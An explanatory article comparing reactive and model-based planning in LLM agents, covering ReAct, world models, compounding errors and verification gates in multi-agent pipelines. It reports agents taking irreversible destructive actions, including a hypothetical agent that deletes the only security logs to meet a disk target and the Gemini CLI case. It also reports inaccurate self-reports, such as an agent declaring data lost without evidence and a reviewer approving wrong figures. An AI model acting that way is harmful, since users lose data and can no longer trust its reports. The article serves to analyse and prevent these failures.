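# Model-Based Planning and Reactive Loops in AI Agents, and Oversight of Their Consequences

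## Acting step by step and planning ahead

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on an environment and reading the results. In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) picks the actions. The surrounding software, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes a tool call, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it writes the next call. Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of OpenAI's coding agent Codex as a loop in which an LLM turns the user's input into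 tool calls or replies.

At a conference in June 2025, the software engineer Solomon Hykes jokingly defined an agent as "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each turn of the loop can change something real, so much depends on when the agent finds out what it changed.

In a reactive loop, an agent observes, picks one action, executes it and observes again. It has no separate step that predicts outcomes, so it finds out what an action does after taking it. An agent can also try to predict the outcome beforehand with a world model, which is anything that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a prediction of what follows. In model-based planning, the agent chooses an action by comparing the predicted outcomes of several candidates.

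The contrast between planning ahead and acting step by step is decades older than language models. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built around 1970 for the robot Shakey, described each action by its preconditions and the facts it adds and deletes, then searched for a sequence of actions leading from the present facts to the goal. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that used layers of simple behaviours to connect sensors to motors, with no central model of the room. He argued that the world is its own best model. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) combined planning and reacting in one learner, which acted directly on what it had learned so far, built a model from its real experience, and practised on that model's predictions between real steps. Recent work on LLM agents draws on STRIPS and Dyna. *GATS* (2026) uses STRIPS-style action descriptions in a tree-search planner,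 while *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) traces learned world models from Dyna to MuZero, a DeepMind program that uses a learned model to plan its moves in chess and Go.

### States, actions and the agent policy

In a hypothetical example, a server's 500 GB disk holds 480 GB of files, and an operator asks an agent to bring it below 80 per cent full (400 GB). Three directories are big enough to matter, and the agent can delete the 30 GB cache, delete the 90 GB of logs or move the 120 GB archive of old projects to a second disk.

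| Symbol | Name and meaning | In the disk task |
|---|---|---|
| $s_t$ | State: everything true of the environment at step $t$ | Every file, every backup, every program that reads them |
| $o_t$ | Observation: the part of the state that reaches the agent | The text that a disk-usage command prints |
| $a_t$ | Action | "Delete the cache" |
| $T$ | Transition function: $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$ | What the server really does when the command runs |
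| $R$ | Reward: a number for how well the task went | 1 if the disk ends below 80 per cent, otherwise 0 |
| $c_t$ | Context: $(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ | All commands and printed results so far |
| $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ | Agent policy: maps what the agent has seen to its next action | The LLM, reading that record and writing a command |
| $W$ | World model: $\hat{s}_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)$ | A forecast of the server's condition, made before the command runs |

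Much of the trouble arises because the observation $o_t$ leaves out part of the state $s_t$. For example, the state includes whether a second copy of the logs exists, but no disk-usage command shows this. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore model web tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees $o_t$ and has to guess the rest. In practice, a world model for an LLM agent works from the context because the full state isn't available.

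The transition function $T$ comes in two common variants. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a $T$ that returns a probability distribution over next states, which suits environments where the same command can have different results. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses a deterministic $T$ that is undefined for some pairs of state and action. An action whose preconditions fail, such as moving the archive to a disk without room for it, then has no next state.

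The hat on $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ marks a prediction. Applying $W$ repeatedly to its own output gives a rollout, $\hat{s}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{s}_{t+H}$, and the number of steps $H$ is the lookahead depth. An agent policy is unrelated to policies in the sense of company rules, and rules about what an agent may do are called safety rules.

The reward in the table is 1 if the disk is below 80 per cent, regardless of what the agent destroyed to get there. Gu and colleagues use the same kind of reward, a single bit for task completion, as do many benchmarks.

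### The ReAct loop

The standard reactive loop for LLMs comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". It runs as follows.

1. The software places the task, a few worked examples and the first observation in the context.
2. The model writes a thought, in ordinary language: what the goal breaks down into, what the last result means, what to try next.
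3. The model writes an action from the set $A$ of available actions.
4. The software executes that action, and the environment moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$.
5. The software appends the new observation to the context.
6. The cycle returns to line 2, until the model writes a finishing action or the steps run out.

Yao and colleagues expand the action set from $A$ to $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought is an action from $\mathcal{L}$. It doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, and only adds to the context that later actions depend on. The loop doesn't require the model to predict $s_{t+1}$ before line 4 runs, although the model can do so in a thought.

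For question answering, the environment was Wikipedia, with three actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. In one worked example from the prompts, the question is the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The person who wrote the example searches for the orogeny, looks up "eastern sector", reads that it extends into the High Plains, and searches for those. The result shows that the name refers to two different regions. The writer adds "United States" to the next search and finds the elevation, 1,800 to 7,000 feet, so the ambiguous search added one step.

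The original ReAct results are four years old and come from a now outdated model, Google's PaLM-540B, but they still explain why the design spread. On ALFWorld, a text game about finding and handling household objects, ReAct solved 71% of 134 unseen games with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. The best prompt without thoughts solved 45%, and BUTLER, a system trained on about 100,000 expert games per task type, solved 37%. On WebShop, a simulated store, ReAct bought a fully correct product in 40% of cases, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

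The results were closer on question answering. On Fever, a set of claims to verify, ReAct scored 60.9% against 56.3% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but takes no actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, ReAct scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues then read 50 failed HotpotQA runs of each method. Hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% came from faulty reasoning, including runs that repeated the same thoughts and actions, and 23% came from unhelpful search results.

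Researchers disagree about how much of ReAct's gain comes from the thoughts. When Yao and colleagues restricted the thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, the best ALFWorld score fell from 71% to 53%, which suggests that their content matters. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It attributes ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and reports that performance falls after changes as small as swapping in synonyms. This objection to the thoughts does not affect the simpler benefit of seeing what each action did.

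### What an observation can repair

The reactive loop's main strength is that new observations can correct the agent's mistakes. If the agent thinks a directory holds 100 GB when it holds 30 GB, the next disk-usage reading corrects that belief, and the agent does not need to know how the mistake arose. Because the agent does not have to predict anything, it does not need a model.

However, the agent has to check the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built 50 planning tasks in which some tool calls inspect the state and others change it. A successful change returned only an acknowledgement, so the agent had to query the state to see the result. ReAct agents queried the state before only 6.4% of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. An inapplicable action ended the run, and 67% of ReAct's runs on solvable tasks ended that way. The best ReAct agent,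 which used GPT-4o, solved 40% of the solvable tasks. The same model solved 77.5% when it reasoned first and submitted a complete plan without acting.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also prove that acting need not have been a handicap, because an agent in their environment can read the task, write the same plan and then execute it. The results warrant some caution because the experimenters tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, which they picked for their lack of training in long reasoning, and ran each configuration once per task. Any illegal action also ended the attempt, which prevented the agents from recovering from mistakes, a strength of the reactive loop. The experimenters concede that returning an error message and allowing another try would have favoured the agents.

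Some real mistakes nonetheless resemble fatal errors. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can practically undo, so the agent observes the result too late to use it. Such actions are common on the web. On Amazon alone, Gu and colleagues list submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings. In its review of agent designs, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes ReAct as vulnerable to myopia. This weakness does the most harm when actions are irreversible, because the loop can correct a mistake only after making it.

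The 2022 experiments could not have shown this. Yao and colleagues state in their ethics note that they kept dangerous actions out of the action set and that the models could not make real purchases on WebShop. A wrong move wasted a step or failed a test case. This was a responsible way to run the study, but it means that the reactive loop's early success rates were measured under conditions where acting first and looking afterwards did little harm.

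### Propose, predict, compare, act

Model-based planning inserts two steps before the action. The agent proposes a set of candidate actions $A_t$. For each candidate $a$ it asks the world model what would follow, to a depth of $H$ steps. It then scores the predicted futures and executes the candidate with the best one:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} \ \mathrm{score}\big(\hat{s}_{t+1}(a), \dots, \hat{s}_{t+H}(a)\big)$$

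WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues' web-browsing system, uses language models for every part of planning. One call suggests clicks and keystrokes, another describes in a sentence or two how the page would change after each, and a third judges whether the result brings the task closer to completion. For rollouts longer than one step, the model must also predict its own next action on a page it has only predicted.

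After the comparison, WebDreamer executes only the first action of the winning rollout, then reads the real page and starts again from there. Engineers have long controlled industrial processes this way, using a method called model predictive control. Every turn still ends with a real observation, so the agent can correct its mistakes as a reactive loop does. It can also reject an action without having taken it. However, planning requires extra computation at each step and makes the agent dependent on the quality of the predictions and scores.

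### Four activities that pass for planning

Researchers use the word "planning" for at least four activities. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), classifies 182 of its 1,547 papers on long-running agents under planning. Of those, 162 concern breaking a task into steps, 9 concern search, and 11 concern world models. An agent described as "planning ahead" is therefore usually making a list of steps.

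**Reasoning before acting.** The model writes text about the task before it writes an action, as in line 2 of the ReAct loop. In the server example, it might write "the logs are probably old". The text can be long, and it can branch. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 prompting method, the model develops several lines of reasoning and drops the weak ones. All of this happens in the model's own text. *Lookahead-R* (2026) criticizes earlier agent planners for mostly simulating steps of textual reasoning and leaving out what a tool will do when it runs.

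In plan-then-execute, the agent writes out a sequence of steps and then carries them out. "Delete the cache, delete the logs, check the disk" is a plan, and an agent can write it without predicting what deleting the logs would do. Written plans have advantages in orderly settings. Chen and colleagues report that, on data-handling tasks, agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when needed matched the accuracy of step-by-step agents with two to three times fewer tokens. They also report that plans written before any contact with the environment routinely violate its constraints, which is a common failing of this approach.

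**Searching by trying** means that the agent executes an action for real, looks at the result, then goes back and tries another. The real result is more accurate than any forecast, but going back is hard. The tree-search agent that Gu and colleagues use for comparison records the actions that led to each page. To return to a page, it resets a test copy of the website and replays those actions from the start. An agent can't reset a live website such as Amazon. On the disk-space server, this kind of search would mean deleting the logs to see what happens, which is acceptable only if someone took a snapshot first.

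**Predicting outcomes.** The agent uses a world model to predict what each candidate action would do, then compares the predictions without changing the environment. Only this activity is model-based planning. Rejected actions have no effects outside the computer's memory, but the information the agent uses may be false.

Published descriptions blur these distinctions. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a well-known 2023 method, uses an LLM both to suggest moves and to evaluate them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* credits it with choosing among candidates before the agent commits to irreversible tool calls. *Lookahead-R* groups it with methods that explore reasoning text and typically have to query the environment for feedback. Anyone worried about the consequences of such a system needs to know where the results of a rejected action appeared, because if they appeared in the real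 environment, the agent had already taken the action before rejecting it.

### One disk, two loops

Suppose the agent on the full server is reactive. It runs a disk-usage command and finds 480 GB in use. An outdated note in the server's documentation puts the cache at 100 GB, so the agent first assumes that clearing the cache will be enough. It deletes the cache, checks again, and finds 450 GB still in use, or 90 per cent of the disk. The agent sees its mistake at once, and the deletion does no harm because the cache will rebuild itself.

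The agent now lists the large directories and sees 90 GB of logs. It reasons that old logs are clutter and deletes them. It then sees that disk usage is down to 360 GB, or 72 per cent, reports success and receives a reward of 1. Two days later the security team asks for the logs, which were the only record of a break-in. Every observation the agent received was accurate, but none of them included this fact before it deleted the logs.

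A planning agent starts with the same full disk and lists the directories first. It then uses a world model to predict the result of each of its three candidate actions, looking one step ahead.

| Candidate | Predicted disk use | Predicted side effects | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cache | 450 GB (90%) | Slower pages while the cache rebuilds | Yes, it refills by itself |
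| Delete the logs | 390 GB (78%) | Loss of the only record of recent access | No |
| Move the archive | 360 GB (72%) | Programs that use the old location fail | Yes, by moving it back |

Deleting the cache misses the target, but the other two candidates meet it, so the choice between them depends on the score. If the planner scores predicted states only with the reward $R$, deleting the logs and moving the archive both earn 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The prediction includes the warning about the access record, but the warning doesn't affect the score. If the score also subtracts a penalty for irreversible losses, moving the archive scores higher, so the agent moves it and reads the disk again. If the second disk is too small, the copy fails with the original files still in place (provided that the move command copies before it deletes), and the agent goes back to its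 remaining options, much as a reactive agent would.

The good outcome depends on a single cell of that table. If the world model had wrongly predicted that a nightly backup held the same logs, deleting them would have looked about as harmless as moving the archive. The planner could then have deleted them too, with a more convincing justification than the reactive agent gave.

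## How a false belief spreads through one agent's run

If the planner on the full server deletes the logs because it wrongly predicts a backup, it acts on a false belief once. The same belief can do more damage in a longer run, because the agent's conclusions stay in its context and a wrong one can lead to many actions that only make sense if it is true. "Belief" here means a claim that the agent's later actions take for granted, whether or not the model wrote it down.

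### The Gemini CLI case

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, tried Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line. He described himself as a curious product manager, not a developer, according to a Mashable report relayed by Slashdot. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

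The only account of what followed is Gupta's own write-up, which includes text from the session. Readers criticized it in detail on the forum Hacker News, and the site frontpage reproduces their discussion.

1. The agent reported that it could not rename a folder while working inside it. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which creates a folder. The two dots stand for the parent of the current folder, in this case Gupta's desktop. The agent carried on as if the command had worked.
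3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk covers files but not subfolders. When the agent then listed the folder it was working in, the files had gone and the subfolders were still there.
4. It started moving the subfolders one at a time.
5. Gupta looked on his desktop and found no new folder. The agent searched several times and found nothing either.
6. The agent reviewed its commands and printed that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It added: "I have lost your data."

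Gupta's write-up attributed the loss to a failed `mkdir`, which left no destination folder. It explained that when the destination of a Windows `move` does not exist, the command treats the last part of the destination as a new file name. With three files, the first move would turn `a.txt` into a file called "anuraag_xyz project", the second would replace that file with `b.txt`, and the third would replace it with `c.txt`, so only the last file would survive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records the event as a user's report of moves that overwrote all but one file. A WinBuzzer press report, which the database carries, also describes deleted files.

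The files had survived. A Hacker News commenter quotes a later message from Gupta on Gemini CLI's bug tracker, in which he says that a deeper search found them in the root folder of his C: drive and apologises for the alarm. The overwriting theory had been weak from the start. Gupta had warned readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and that AI had helped him write the analysis. Two commenters pointed out that `move *` stops with an error when it has several files and no destination folder. One added that the last file should still have been on the desktop, and guessed that `mkdir` had created the folder in the wrong place. That would fit with the files being on the C: drive, though nobody in the discussion establishes how they got there.

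The run therefore contained two false beliefs. The first was that a folder on the desktop was receiving the files. Every command after step 2 was reasonable if that was true. The agent did check its working folder after the move, but that folder would have looked empty wherever the files had gone. Only checking the destination could have shown whether the files had arrived, and the agent repeatedly printed that it could see nothing outside the project folder. Its shell commands could still change things outside that folder, and an agent with those permissions can make mistakes that it has no way to notice.

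The second false belief was that the files no longer existed. The agent reached it by rereading its own commands, without any new observation. "Unknown location" was correct, and the claim of lost data went beyond the evidence. This second belief travelled further than the first. Gupta wrote that the agent's responses and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole", and the incident entry still describes a permanent deletion. (Errors that pass from one agent to another follow a similar path.)

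### The arithmetic of compounding

Long runs are fragile even when each step is quite reliable. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent of each other, and that a single error ruins the run. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$P(n) = p^n.$$

To find how long a run can be before its chance of success falls to some level $s$, set $p^n = s$, take logarithms of both sides to get $n \ln p = \ln s$, and solve for $n$:

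$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, a 100-step run succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Half of all runs succeed at a length of $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99$, or about 69 steps.

Suppose the agent catches and repairs 75% of its errors before they matter. Of the 1% of steps that go wrong, a quarter stay wrong, so the effective reliability per step is 99.75%. A 100-step run then succeeds about 78% of the time, and the length at which half of runs succeed rises to 277 steps, four times what it was without repairs.

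| Effective reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | 50% length | 90% length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.75% (99% with three quarters of errors repaired) | 78% | 277 steps | 42 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the length of run an agent can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, from assumptions like those Yann LeCun made in a 2023 talk, where he showed a slide calling such language models "doomed". They conclude, more optimistically, that an improvement too small to notice on a single-step test can add hundreds of steps to a run.

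The last column of the table matters more to anyone who has to trust the agent. Few people would run a program on a server if it had only a 50% chance of success, and at 99% reliability per step, the agent's chance of a run without errors drops to about 90% after only 10 steps. The formula also counts a misspelt log message and a misplaced folder as one error each, although the second can misdirect every command that follows.

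### Does one error make the next more likely?

The formula assumes a constant error rate. This has some support as an approximation, since the philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant failure rate describes fairly well how agents' success declines as tasks get longer. But an average over many tasks can look steady even if the rate changes within individual runs, and finding out whether it does requires a controlled experiment.

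Sinha and colleagues used a simple addition task to test how well models carry out a plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first word is "table" (40) and the second is "river" (−15), the correct total is 40 after the first turn and 25 after the second. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies all the facts, so any error comes from carrying out the steps.

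The study's accuracy measure counts a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. A model that has 50 where it should have 40, and then adds −15 to get 35, has made no new mistake. This separates errors that a model carries forward from new ones. As far as anyone can tell, most of the errors in the Gemini CLI run were carried forward from one wrong belief about a folder, and the commands that followed were consistent with that belief.

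Most of the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy may have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained the models' own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, with the length unchanged, the errors are responsible for the additional decline.

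Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with a perfect history, and it fell further with each increase in the error rate. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they still got worse when it contained errors. The proposed explanation is that a language model learns to continue its context in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. The same tendency is useful when the context contains good worked examples.

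Muru Zhang and colleagues reported an earlier hint of this in 2023. They described hallucinations that "snowball", where a model commits to a wrong answer and then makes more false claims to support it. Sinha and colleagues cite that result as consistent with theirs.

Self-conditioning cannot reduce $p^n$, the probability of a run without errors, because in such a run the model has no mistakes of its own to read. For the same reason, it cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. The effect starts after the first error, when the run already counts as a failure under the simple formula. It makes failed runs worse, and it makes repair less valuable if the repaired mistake stays visible in the context.

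As a made-up example, suppose that the first mistake by the agent with 99% reliability that repairs three quarters of its errors raises its error rate from 1% to 3% for the rest of the run, even if the agent repairs that mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then about 68% instead of 78%. Sinha and colleagues did not test histories in which the model had visibly corrected its errors, so the true effect could be smaller, and seeing a correction might even improve the model's later steps.

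### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have this effect.

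The experimenters offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue the context in the most likely way. The software also removes the reasoning from previous turns, so the model considers each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could perform in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 additions, and Gemini's one in 540. All these models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning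 as an observation about the models of the time, which further training might change.

Reasoning does not always stop errors from spreading. In the running-total task, the context contains the dictionary and all the words, so a model can work out the right answer even if its last one was wrong. Gemini CLI could not have found out where the folder was by reasoning about `mkdir`. It tried to reason about the problem in its step 6 review, and this led to the second false belief. Sinha and colleagues note that their task leaves out many sources of error that real agents face, but they also report self-conditioning on more realistic benchmarks, including ALFWorld and WebShop.

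### Reading back after a write

The most direct remedy is a read-after-write check. After trying to change something, the agent makes a query whose answer would be different if the action had failed. For example, after trying to create a folder, it lists the parent folder and looks for the new name. This adds about one tool call per change, and it works best immediately after the change, before anything else depends on it.

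Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that agents don't reliably make this query on their own, so it is safer for the harness to make it automatically and add the result to the context. The harness should also report to the model whether each command succeeded. One Hacker News commenter describes coding tools that didn't report a failed command to the model, or that cut the command's output so short that it was useless.

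If `mkdir` had failed, such a check would have helped Gupta, because the listing would have shown no folder and the agent would have had no reason to move anything. If the folder had ended up in the wrong place, a query for `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` from the same shell would have started from the same wrong directory and found the folder, so the check would have passed. To catch that error, the agent would have had to ask for the folder's full path and compare it with the desktop's, because a check can't test an assumption it shares with the write.

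The reading tool can also be wrong, in which case the remedy itself creates false beliefs. In a bug report on Google's AI developer forum, *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a user describes a coding agent whose search tool returned no results whenever the agent gave it a full file path. The agent took this to mean the code it was looking for did not exist, and began to invent or destroy code. This is one user's account, but the mechanism is plausible.

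Even rare false alarms can cause trouble. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets 10 of them wrong. A check that catches 75% of errors finds seven or eight. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the correct steps, that adds about ten false alarms, so more than half of the agent's repairs would be to correct steps. An agent should therefore confirm an alarm in a second way before it deletes or rewrites anything.

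A read-back also covers only what the agent thinks to check. When the agent on the full server deletes the logs, a disk check will confirm that the deletion worked and that usage is below the target. But the agent's false belief was about a backup, and the agent needed to look for it before deleting anything.

### Fresh context, fresh facts and fresh attempts

A model that reads its own earlier mistakes can become more likely to make new ones, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues found that dropping the earlier history to remove these mistakes reduced the effect in non-thinking models. Asking the models to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

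When the task is a sum, the harness can discard everything except the words and the dictionary. A software project is harder to cut down because someone or something has to decide what the agent still needs. The usual method is to write a summary. This removes earlier errors from the context, but if the summary reads "created the project folder and moved the files into it", it keeps the false belief and drops the commands and outputs that might have exposed it. A summary can do less harm if it records the evidence for each claim, for example "`mkdir` returned no error; nobody has checked the destination".

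Deleting context can also remove facts that exist nowhere else. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion describes GitHub Copilot mangling a file and then deleting it to recreate it from context, which no longer held enough of the original. The commenter could undo the change and habitually saved versions first.

Keeping facts outside the context and having the agent look them up each time it needs them works better. The agent would check that the folder exists before running a command that relies on it, even if an earlier message includes a confident claim that it does. This protects against both kinds of propagation, because the agent doesn't carry the old mistake forward or have to rely on a record full of errors. But the source has to be correct and independent of the agent. Rereading the outdated note about the 100 GB cache wouldn't correct the error, and a progress file that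 the agent wrote itself only records what it believed at the time.

Rereading also works only if the agent accepts what it finds. One user in the same discussion reports spending half an hour trying to convince Gemini that it had described a GitHub file incorrectly. Gemini kept referring to functions that the file did not contain. Anecdotes like these can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that access to the right source isn't always enough.

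Retrying is easy and popular, but it helps less when the attempts share the same error. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is $1 - 0.63^3$, or about 75%. But attempts are not always independent. An agent that runs `mkdir` again from the same wrong place will get the same wrong folder, and three attempts by the same model can share a misunderstanding of the task. When Sinha and colleagues had models answer several times and took a majority vote, the length of task the models could handle rose only marginally.

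The 75% figure also holds only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, which raises all the same difficulties of checking. Each attempt must also start from a clean state. This is easy for an arithmetic problem but often impossible on a live system, where the first attempt may have moved half the files. Creating a folder twice does no harm, but an agent that doesn't see an order confirmation and tries again may place the order twice, so it has to find out what the last attempt did before retrying.

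## How a false fact spreads from one agent to the next

When several agents share a task, each one works from text that another agent wrote. An agent working alone can usually reread its old tool outputs if a figure looks wrong, because they are still in its context. If an agent receives only a summary, it cannot check the figures unless it can access the source.

### One wrong figure, four agents

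*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) follows errors through a pipeline that writes financial reports. A Researcher agent extracts figures from a company's filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a short report, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

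Their example is a wrong figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses it to compute a yearly increase of 8.3%. The Writer attributes the increase to "supply chain disruptions", and the Reviewer approves the analysis as sound. An 8.3% increase implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so by the example's own numbers costs actually fell by 4%, and the Writer has explained an increase that didn't happen. A reader of the finished report would have to look up the cost figure in the filing and redo the Analyst's calculation to discover this.

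To measure how often this happens, Singh and Pawar took 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions with known answers about real company filings. They altered two or three numbers in each of the Researcher's outputs, 346 numbers in all, shifting amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked each agent's text. GPT-4o checked it for suspicious claims without access to sources. A simple program compared the numbers with the correct answers, extracts from the filings and the Researcher's unaltered output.

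| Text from | Form of the error | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raw number | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | Percentage or ratio derived from it | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | Approved conclusion | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Neither detector found 82 of the errors in the final text. Singh and Pawar also state that every error was detectable in the Researcher's output, but their own figure for that stage is 97.7%. Their data show only that at least one detector found each error at one or more of the four stages.

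Some of the decline may come from agents leaving numbers out, because the percentages count all 346 errors at every stage, whether or not they still appear in the text. In a later run with a different model and no checks, 92.2% of the errors still appeared in the Analyst's text but only 65.9% in the Writer's. If the first pipeline lost numbers at a similar rate, some of the 82 errors were no longer in the report. The strongest evidence that rewriting makes errors harder to check therefore comes from the Analyst's step, where number matching fell by 19 points although few errors had disappeared.

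### Gates with access to the answers

A verification gate is a check between two steps or agents that can stop or correct a claim before the next one uses it. Singh and Pawar tested gates in a pipeline of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. They ran the pipeline with no checks, with one check on the finished report, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
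|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of injected errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. This comparison is unfair because the end check could only record errors, not correct the report or send it back, so it could not have lowered the survival rate. The improvement of 2.3 points, or eight errors, is presumably chance variation between runs. In the first experiment, number matching still found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's text, so an end check that could return the report might have removed many of them.

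The gates also had access to the right answers. Singh and Pawar label them "RAG", short for retrieval-augmented generation, but explain that they retrieve nothing. Each gate is a program that compares the numbers in the text with reference values, allows a difference of 2%, and attaches a correction when they don't match. Most pipelines have no such list of answers. A gate would have to extract the figure from the filing, and if it used the Researcher's method it could make the Researcher's mistake. (A read-after-write check fails in the same way when it shares an assumption with the write.)

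Language models without reference values did worse, even on the Researcher's raw numbers. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five models tested, found 87.0%. Wrong percentages were easier to find than wrong dollar amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98% of the percentages and 70% of the amounts. A profit margin 12 points too high can look absurd, while a cost figure 15% too high usually looks fine. Newer models may do better, but they can't tell by reasoning alone that a plausible number is wrong. The results also don't count false alarms, so a model that flagged almost everything would have scored well.

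The 16.2% is therefore what gates can achieve under nearly ideal conditions, when the numerical errors are large and the list of answers is reliable. Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%, which they think may be more common in some fields.

Gating seems to have lowered report quality, but it is unclear by how much. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong number without replacing it with the right one, leaving a gap. The quality score measures internal consistency and does not check against the true figures, so a gap lowers the score more than the error would have. The score is also noisy. Reports with an end check scored 0.28 higher than unchecked ones, even though the check could not change them. That difference is larger than the 0.23 by which gated reports scored below unchecked ones.

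### Where to put a gate

The gate after the Researcher flagged 261 of the 346 errors, and all three gates together flagged 266. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend paying for the first gate before any other, and call the third economically unjustified when resources are tight. They also model the gates as a series of hurdles and multiply the share of errors that escapes each one:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

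The gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, less than the roughly 89% that this multiplication predicts. The multiplication assumes that the second gate catches its usual 51.7% of whatever the first gate missed. But nearly all of the second gate's catches were errors that the first had already flagged, and the second and third gates together added only five new ones. All three gates run the same program, so a number that it can't match at one gate because of an odd unit or format will probably get past the others too.

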